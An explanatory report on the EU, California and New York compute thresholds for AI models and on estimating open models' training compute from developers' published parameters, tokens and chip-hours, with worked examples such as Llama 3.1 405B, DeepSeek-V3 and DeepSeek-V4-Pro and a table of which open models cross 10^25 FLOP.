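# Self-reported training compute of open models and the regulatory FLOP thresholds

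## What the compute thresholds are and what they mean for open models

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or assessing the model for large-scale dangers. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

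An open model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Outsiders can count the parameters, but they cannot see the training run that produced them. To judge whether the model is above or below a compute threshold, they rely on what the developer reports about that run, such as how much data it used or how many hours its chips ran. Usually nobody else has checked those numbers.

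### What the thresholds count

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a model means repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which chip makers give in operations per second.

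*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Performing 10^25 FLOP in a year would take about 1,000 of these chips, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000. Real training runs achieve less than the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

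The main guide to counting training compute under the EU AI Act is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explains how the Commission interprets the Act but is not binding. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A single compute threshold can therefore replace separate thresholds for model size and amount of training data, and outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its published size and data.

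The EU counts training compute differently at its 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds. At 10^23, where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, it counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. At 10^25, it counts cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 of the Act includes pre-training (the first large run on broad data), fine-tuning (further training after that run) and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). A developer's figure for pre-training alone is therefore a minimum for the compute that counts toward 10^25.

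Heim and Koessler argued against the wider count, which includes fine-tuning. They wrote that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to that, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning, since developers fine-tune the same model many times. The 1% figure describes models up to 2024, so a developer that uses a lot of compute in the later stages can't rely on it.

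### Why legislators chose computation

Legislators want to regulate the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a statute. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the exact capabilities a general-purpose model must have. Tests of a finished model also come too late for duties that begin during development. Developers can estimate compute earlier. According to Recital 112 of the Act, they plan large training runs and reserve the hardware in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold.

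Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages of using training compute. It is easy to calculate, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without weakening the model, whereas it could tune a model's score on a particular test. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming what they call an optimistic price for renting chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

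Their list also includes external verification, in which a cloud company could confirm how much compute a customer used without looking at the model or its data. In the EU this is still mostly a possibility. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

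Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is only approximate. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, and improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, and that a developer's obligations should depend on closer tests of its model.

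### The lines and their legal status

| Line | Source | Legal status | Applies from | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Non-binding sign that a model is general-purpose | 2 August 2025 | Providers give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request (open models exempt under conditions) |
| 10^25 FLOP | AI Act, Article 51(2) | Binding; rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers notify the Commission within two weeks |
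| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | State law | 1 January 2026 | Developers report serious safety incidents to the state; large ones also send it summaries of risk assessments |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act as amended | State law | 1 January 2027 | Large developers report safety incidents to the state |
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | October 2023 | Companies notified the federal government |

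The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply at all. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that amount and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that ignores them risks enforcement action.

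The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the category with the heaviest duties, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 51, the European Union's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

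California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists as enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that this total includes fine-tuning. Most of the law's obligations apply only to "large" developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. An open-model developer with less revenue can therefore exceed the compute threshold and still be exempt from most of the obligations.

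The California Legislature's bill *Artificial intelligence models* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, every frontier developer has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Outsiders are unlikely to learn much from these filings, because the law exempts both the incident reports and the risk assessments from California's public records act, according to a bill summary from Plural, a legislative tracker.

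President Biden issued the federal order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. As Heim and Koessler describe it, the order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests.

### What an open model loses at 10^25

Of these thresholds, 10^25 FLOP matters most to open models, because the EU gives them a partial exemption that ends there. The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that places a model on the EU market under its own name. Posting weights in a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. The rule covers providers anywhere in the world and includes free releases made in the course of a commercial activity. Hosting the files does not make the company that runs the repository the provider.

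A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, and separate documentation for firms that build the model into their own products. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers of freely licensed models below the compute threshold from both sets of documentation and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary because, the Commission explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind the model.

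Once a model counts as a systemic-risk model, an open licence no longer exempts its provider from any of the Act's documentation duties. Providers of both open and closed models must then add model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The provider of an open model must also produce all the documentation the Act had excused it from, which the provider of a closed model already has in place. A small difference in the compute total can therefore change an open developer's obligations far more than a closed one's.

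A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and its provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Bans on commercial use, caps on the number of users and compulsory commercial licences all disqualify a model, while requirements to credit the author and proportionate safety restrictions do not. Some models that anyone can download will not qualify, so their providers must supply the full documentation even below 10^25 FLOP and have no exemption to lose by crossing that threshold.

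An exempt provider that estimates its own training compute at below 10^25 FLOP also has no duty to prepare the technical documentation where the AI Office would look for that figure. This documentation includes information on a model's computational resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines do tell providers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life, and the Commission can ask for information.

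Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to back such a request with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August and include powers to evaluate models and restrict access to the market. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

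### Whether the rules have changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, amended the AI Act but did not change the compute threshold. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for. Its amendments skip from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6), so the provisions on classification and on the duties of model providers (Articles 51 to 55) are unchanged. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, still has the chapter on general-purpose models applying from August 2025 and enforcement starting in August 2026.

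Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. This form of secondary legislation takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Omnibus preserves this power, but the Commission has not used it to change the threshold, and Article 51 keeps its original wording.

It is slightly less clear whether the guidelines have changed, because a law firm's client note gives conflicting dates. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 and, further down, to 28 April 2026. The European Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. The note's first date probably has the wrong year, since the day and month match and the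 note describes the same 10^23 criterion. The April date may refer to formal adoption, which the Future of Life Institute, in its *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), expected once the text existed in all EU languages. Neither date suggests a different way of counting compute, so the July 2025 text is the appropriate reference.

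## Estimating training compute from a developer's own report

The annex to the Commission's guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. The architecture method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data. The hardware method multiplies chip time by the speed at which the chips ran. A provider may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. For some open models, the developer has published the inputs for both methods, so an outsider can estimate the training compute both ways and compare the results.

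### The architecture method

For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission gives this approximation, which it credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, two for each of three matrix multiplications. Most of a model's parameters are entries in large matrices. For each token, the forward pass produces the model's prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One calculates how the prediction error depends on the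 inputs to each layer, and the other how it depends on the parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the three multiplications as Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters by making 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give an estimate 164 times too low.

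The Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent open models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The Commission's more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in one full pass, applies to these models. In practice, estimators keep the formula and use P for the number of active parameters, those each token uses. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, states this convention in its compute estimates for open models.

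### The hardware method

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the average share of peak speed they achieved. Developers often publish the product of N and L in chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to chip-seconds. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates compute for each period and adds the results. If it used several kinds of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

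The manufacturer's data sheet gives a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and how much depends on the run. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, and one of them suggests how rough that assumption can be. In that example, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as in any of the Commission's other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50%, or they spent much of the time on something other than training a one-billion-parameter model.

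### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient first case because it is dense and Meta published its own total. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is also the figure Meta states, so Meta very likely used the same formula.

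For the hardware method, the model card Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The technical report gives the speed per chip as 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, depending on the stage of pre-training, or 38% to 43% of the peak. That speed already combines H and U. With 400 trillion, the rate for the configuration with 16,384 chips and a normal context length, the sum is:

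(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (400 × 10^12) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17% more than the architecture method gives. The lowest and highest reported speeds give 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25.

Part of the gap comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in its context. The compute it requires grows with the length of the context, and 6 · P · D leaves it out. In NVIDIA's published breakdown of the operations needed to train this model, attention adds about 8% to the 6 · P · D figure at the 8,192-token length Meta used for most of pre-training, raising it to 4.1 × 10^25. NVIDIA counts every pair of tokens, but a language model only relates each token to those before it. Counting only the necessary half of the pairs adds about 4%.

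The reported hours probably explain the rest of the difference. Meta describes them as the total time needed to train the model and does not split them by stage. After pre-training on contexts of 8,192 tokens, Meta trained the model on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and then fine-tuned it, which also took chip time. The hours may also include time lost to breakdowns (faulty chips alone interrupted training 148 times in the period Meta analysed), while the reported speeds presumably describe normal running. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 operations by all 30.84 million hours gives 341 trillion operations per second per chip, or about 35% of peak, a little below the range Meta reports.

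For the EU threshold none of this matters much, since every version of the sum is around four times 10^25.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

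DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. Dividing the total by those hours gives the speed each chip must have averaged:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10^12 operations per second

Calculating a utilisation rate from this requires the H800's peak speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, describes the chip as an H100 with slower links between chips and less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which this kind of training does not depend on. The paper's utilisation figures imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, the same as the H100's at 16-bit precision. That peak implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is plausible for a run of this size and almost the same as the rate implied for Llama.

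The follow-up paper also allows a better estimate. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39% of peak, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the reported pre-training hours. They also estimated that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, which gives the same total when multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens.

The simple formula gives 222 billion operations per token (6 × 37 billion) rather than 250 billion, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The speed of 385 trillion operations per second includes only the necessary half of the attention step. Zhao and colleagues also give a speed that includes both halves, 432 trillion, which is 12% higher. The unnecessary half would therefore add about 30 billion operations per token, and the necessary half requires the same number. Subtracting 30 billion from 250 billion leaves 220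 billion, very close to the formula's result.

The training time is also consistent with the other reported figures. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day that Zhao and colleagues measured, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days on 2,048 chips, or about 2.67 million chip-hours. This agreement makes an arithmetic mistake unlikely, but because all the numbers come from DeepSeek, it doesn't show that the inputs are true.

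*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated the same model's training compute using less of DeepSeek's data. It assumed a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reports 2.8 million chip-hours for all stages of training. The prediction still relies on DeepSeek's account of the model's design, but it suggests that the reported hours are about what training such a model requires.

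### Errors and how they show

Comparing the two methods' estimates reveals most mistakes. The table lists the common ones and how each affects the estimates for the two models above.

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Total instead of active parameters | DeepSeek-V3 comes out at 6.0 × 10^25, 18 times too high | The chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed |
| Peak speed at the wrong precision | DeepSeek-V3 comes out at 7.4 × 10^24, twice too high | The hardware figure is about double the architecture figure |
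| Attention left out | Llama about 4% too low at 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 about 11% too low at 4,096 | The architecture figure is somewhat below the hardware figure |
| Recomputed activations included | Up to a third too high | The developer mentions recomputation or activation checkpointing |
| Later stages left out | DeepSeek-V3 loses about 4% of its chip-hours | The developer labels the tokens or hours "pre-training" |
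| Utilisation borrowed from another run | Llama 3.1 70B comes out 60% higher than by the architecture method | The implied utilisation differs widely between sister models |

The Commission's guidelines make it easy to use total parameters by mistake, because they define P as the total number of parameters. That is right for the dense models the formula is meant for, but badly wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. It would put DeepSeek-V3 far above the EU threshold, when its pre-training compute is about a third of the threshold. The check in the table can catch this error for any model with published chip-hours. It divides the claimed compute by the chip-seconds, and if the result exceeds the chip's peak speed, something is wrong with the inputs.

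Chips can do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit one. DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, but the 39% utilization that Zhao and colleagues report is a share of the BF16 peak. Multiplying it by the FP8 peak would double the compute estimate.

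A utilisation rate is meaningful only with the peak it refers to. In NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B on 576 H100s, switching from BF16 to FP8 raised tokens per second by 59%, but the utilisation rate fell from 55% to 44% because the FP8 peak is twice as high.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. Training in FP8 saves a developer time and money but does not reduce its total. The estimate 6 · P · D therefore needs no adjustment for precision.

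Plausible assumptions can combine to produce a large overestimate. Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's full 2.788 million GPU hours by the peak FP8 speed and the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the EU threshold and more than two and a half times what DeepSeek's measured speed supports.

The simple formula omits attention, which makes little difference for Llama at 8,192 tokens. In NVIDIA's breakdown, however, attention compute per token rises in proportion to the context length. At 131,072 tokens, the length Meta used at the end of pre-training, even the necessary half of attention adds about two-thirds to the rest of the compute. Training on a trillion tokens at that length would take roughly 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with the formula's 2.4 × 10^24. Developers usually train on long contexts only briefly, so the effect on the total is much smaller,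 but a developer that trained on them for longer could not use the simple formula.

The guidelines' test for when attention is negligible appears to be misworded. According to a footnote, a model is large enough for the formula if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. At 131,072 tokens that limit would be about 11,000 parameters, which every modern language model far exceeds. The footnote probably means the model's width, the number of values with which it represents each token, because in NVIDIA's breakdown the share of attention depends on the context length relative to the width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is well above one twelfth of the context at 8,192 tokens (683) but not at 131,072 (10,923), so the formula is suitable at the shorter length and may not be at the longer one.

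The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes discard them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises training compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets providers leave the extra operations out of their count because recomputation saves memory and does not train the model any further.

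Whether a hardware estimate includes recomputation depends on how the developer measured utilisation. Meta and DeepSeek both report "model FLOPs utilisation", which counts only the operations the model itself requires, so their rates need no correction. A rate based on everything the chips executed would also include recomputed operations. The difference would be small in these two cases because Meta did not recompute activations at 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek recomputed only some steps that required little compute.

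The published total for a model often covers only its pre-training. DeepSeek gives an unusually clear breakdown for DeepSeek-V3: 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. It notes that these figures exclude earlier research and test runs. Under the EU guidelines, the later stages count toward the total, but exploratory research need not count if it helped the model only through what the developer's staff learned from it. Generating synthetic data can add compute that none of these hours include, and for models with heavy reinforcement learning, the later stages may be far larger than DeepSeek-V3's.

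Meta's model card lists 7.0 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 70B. If its chips matched the utilisation Meta reports for the 405B model (400 trillion operations per second), training took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, right at the EU threshold. The architecture method, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the two estimates to agree, the 70B model's chips must have averaged only 25% of peak. The same calculation for the 8B model gives 14%.

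The smaller models may have run less efficiently, or their hours may include other work. Either way, the architecture-based estimate is better for the 70B model, because anyone can count its parameters and Meta states the approximate number of tokens, whereas the utilisation rate comes from a different run.

### Misread inputs

Some errors come from copying the wrong number. Notebookcheck's article on the release of Llama 3.1 405B gave the model's training time as 39.3 million hours and its data as 16.55 trillion tokens. Both numbers are in Meta's documents, but the hours are the total for all three sizes of the model, and the token count is one Meta derived from its scaling laws for a model of this kind. Using the token count would raise the architecture estimate by 6%, and using the hours would raise the hardware estimate by 27%.

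Mistakes in units cause larger errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests automated fact-checking, includes the claim that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times too many. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, that would mean about 155 years of training. An AI model spotted the error, but a human annotator marked the claim as correct.

The AI model's correction wrongly describes the well-known training cost of $5.6 million as an estimate by outsiders. DeepSeek's own report gives the cost as $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour. It is best to take inputs from the developer's own report, together with their row or column labels.

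### The 30% margin

The Commission requires a provider's estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when the provider makes its estimate before training ends. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

The margin is 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is in effect stating that the true total lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true total above the 10^25 threshold, and any estimate below about 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total below it. The margin sets how accurate the estimate has to be and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

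The simple formula meets this standard for both models. The 17% gap between the two Llama estimates is within the margin. For DeepSeek-V3, adding attention, context extension and post-training raises the formula's estimate from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at the same speed throughout. That 18% increase is also within the margin. The Commission's default of 50% utilisation gives an estimate outside the margin for Llama 3.1 405B: 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 45% above Meta's own figure.

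However, the formula's omissions always lower the estimate, because attention, long-context training and post-training each add compute. These omissions don't matter at DeepSeek-V3's size, but a provider whose formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its model had the same 18% of additional compute. A provider that close to the threshold should count the operations in each stage directly or use its own measured speeds.

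## Which open models exceed the thresholds on their own figures

At least three open models exceed 10^25 FLOP on their developers' published numbers: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below that threshold by the simple formula, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on the operations the formula omits. None of the models in the table below reaches 10^26.

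The table is current as of 5 December 2026 and covers pre-training only. A stated figure is a total the developer publishes. A derived figure is calculated from the developer's parameters and tokens (6 × active parameters × tokens) or from its chip-hours. An outside estimate uses other evidence, such as benchmark scores or hardware. A dash does not mean the developer has withheld the number.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
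|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Above 10^25 on the developer's figures* | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10^25 | Stated |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340B | 340B | about 9T (implied) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Derived |
| Inkling | 2026 | 975B | 41B | 45T | 1.1 × 10^25 | Derived |
| *Above 10^25 only by outside estimate* | | | | | | |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | – | – | – | 3.0 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
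| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | – | – | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| *Near the line* | | | | | | |
| Ling-2.5-1T | 2026 | 1T | 63B | 29T | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Derived |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10^24 | Derived |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72B | 72B | about 18T (implied) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Derived |
| *Below the line* | | | | | | |
| Ling-1T | 2025 | 1T | about 50B | over 20T | 6.0 × 10^24 | Derived |
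| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1T | 32B | about 30.5T | 5.9 × 10^24 | Derived |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | Derived |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1T | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10^24 | Derived |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | about 120B | – | – | 3.0 × 10^24 | Derived (chip-hours) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B | 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10^24 | Derived |
| Marin 535B | 2026 | 535B | 23B | 18T (planned) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Derived |
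| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400B | 13B | 17T | 1.3 × 10^24 | Derived |
| *Token count missing* | | | | | | |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | – | Reaches 10^25 at 16T tokens | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550B | 55B | – | Reaches 10^25 at 30T tokens | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552B | 8B input, 16B output | – | Reaches 10^25 at about 100T tokens | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1T | – | – | No answer | – |

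### Above the line on the developer's numbers

Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B are the open models that clearly exceed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calculated the figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. With 340 billion parameters, that figure implies about 9 trillion tokens. Both models would stay above 10^25 even if their true totals were 30% lower, the largest error the Commission tolerates in a provider's estimate.

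Inkling is closer. Thinking Machines Lab reports 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula suits Inkling's mix of text, pictures and sound because the model has no large separate networks for pictures or sound. A lightweight layer converts pictures and sound to the same form as text, and the main model processes everything together. To fall below the threshold, Inkling would need fewer than 37 billion active parameters or fewer than 40.7 trillion tokens, so rounding in the published numbers cannot change the result.

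A 30% error could put the true total as low as 7.7 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. But the formula's main omissions, attention and post-training, both add compute. Raschka, who wrote notes on the model's architecture, describes a post-training stage with more than 30 million reinforcement learning attempts. The estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 is therefore much more likely to be too low than to be so high that the true total falls below the threshold.

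Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* confirms that the weights are public and lists a smaller version with 12 billion active parameters. If Thinking Machines Lab trained the smaller version on the same 45 trillion tokens, the training took about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

### Ling-2.5-1T and how to read a growing dataset

For Ling-2.5-1T, the result depends on one ambiguous sentence. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-2.5-1T*, gives 63 billion active parameters and a pre-training corpus that "expanded from 20T to 29T tokens" compared with the previous generation. (inclusionAI is the open-model group of the Chinese company Ant Group.) If the developer trained the new model from scratch on all 29 trillion tokens, the sum is:

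6 × (63 × 10^9) × (29 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer may instead have continued from the earlier model. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T*, a guide to running the model, gives the previous generation's active parameters as 51 billion. On this reading the first 20 trillion tokens passed through the smaller network, and only the last 9 trillion through the larger one:

6 × [(51 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12) + (63 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12)] ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

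The second reading seems more likely, because the developer describes the new design as a conversion of the old one's attention layers. Both are well within 30% of the threshold. The earlier model, inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, used about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside that range.

This problem predates the sparse models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true total were 30% higher, it would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold.

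### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the inputs for two models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is 3% below the threshold. The body of the report gives exact token counts, but the abstract gives only "more than 32T" for each model. Using 32 trillion would give 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

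Applying the 30% margin to 9.7 × 10^24 gives a range from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, with the threshold inside it.

Rounding alone cannot put V4-Pro over the 10^25 threshold. The largest values that round to 49 billion and 33 trillion are just under 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, which give 9.95 × 10^24. The omitted operations matter more, because they would put the model over the threshold if they added more than about 3% to the original estimate.

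Attention alone could do so. V4-Pro saves compute by compressing its record of earlier tokens. About half of its 61 layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and the rest merge every 128. Each layer also attends to the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek began training on sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that length, a token attends on average to about 640 entries in the first kind of layer and about 140 in the second.

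Attention in V4-Pro has 128 parallel heads, each working with 512 values. For each entry, the model multiplies and adds across all of them twice, once to score the entry and once to use it, which takes about 262,000 operations. Across all layers, this comes to roughly 6 billion operations per token in the forward pass and 19 billion in training, because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. The simple formula gives 294 billion operations per token (6 × 49 billion), so attention adds about 6%, bringing the total to 1.03 × 10^25 operations.

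This is a rough calculation from the published design, and some details pull the other way:

- The 49 billion may include the table that converts each token into numbers. The model looks up those 0.9 billion or so parameters without multiplying by them. Leaving them out lowers the total to about 1.01 × 10^25.
- DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence and prevented tokens from looking at other documents, so tokens in short documents have fewer entries to look back at.
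- DeepSeek later lengthened the sequences to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally a million tokens, which raises the cost of attention again.

On published numbers, then, V4-Pro's pre-training is too close to the threshold to call, and post-training comes on top of it.

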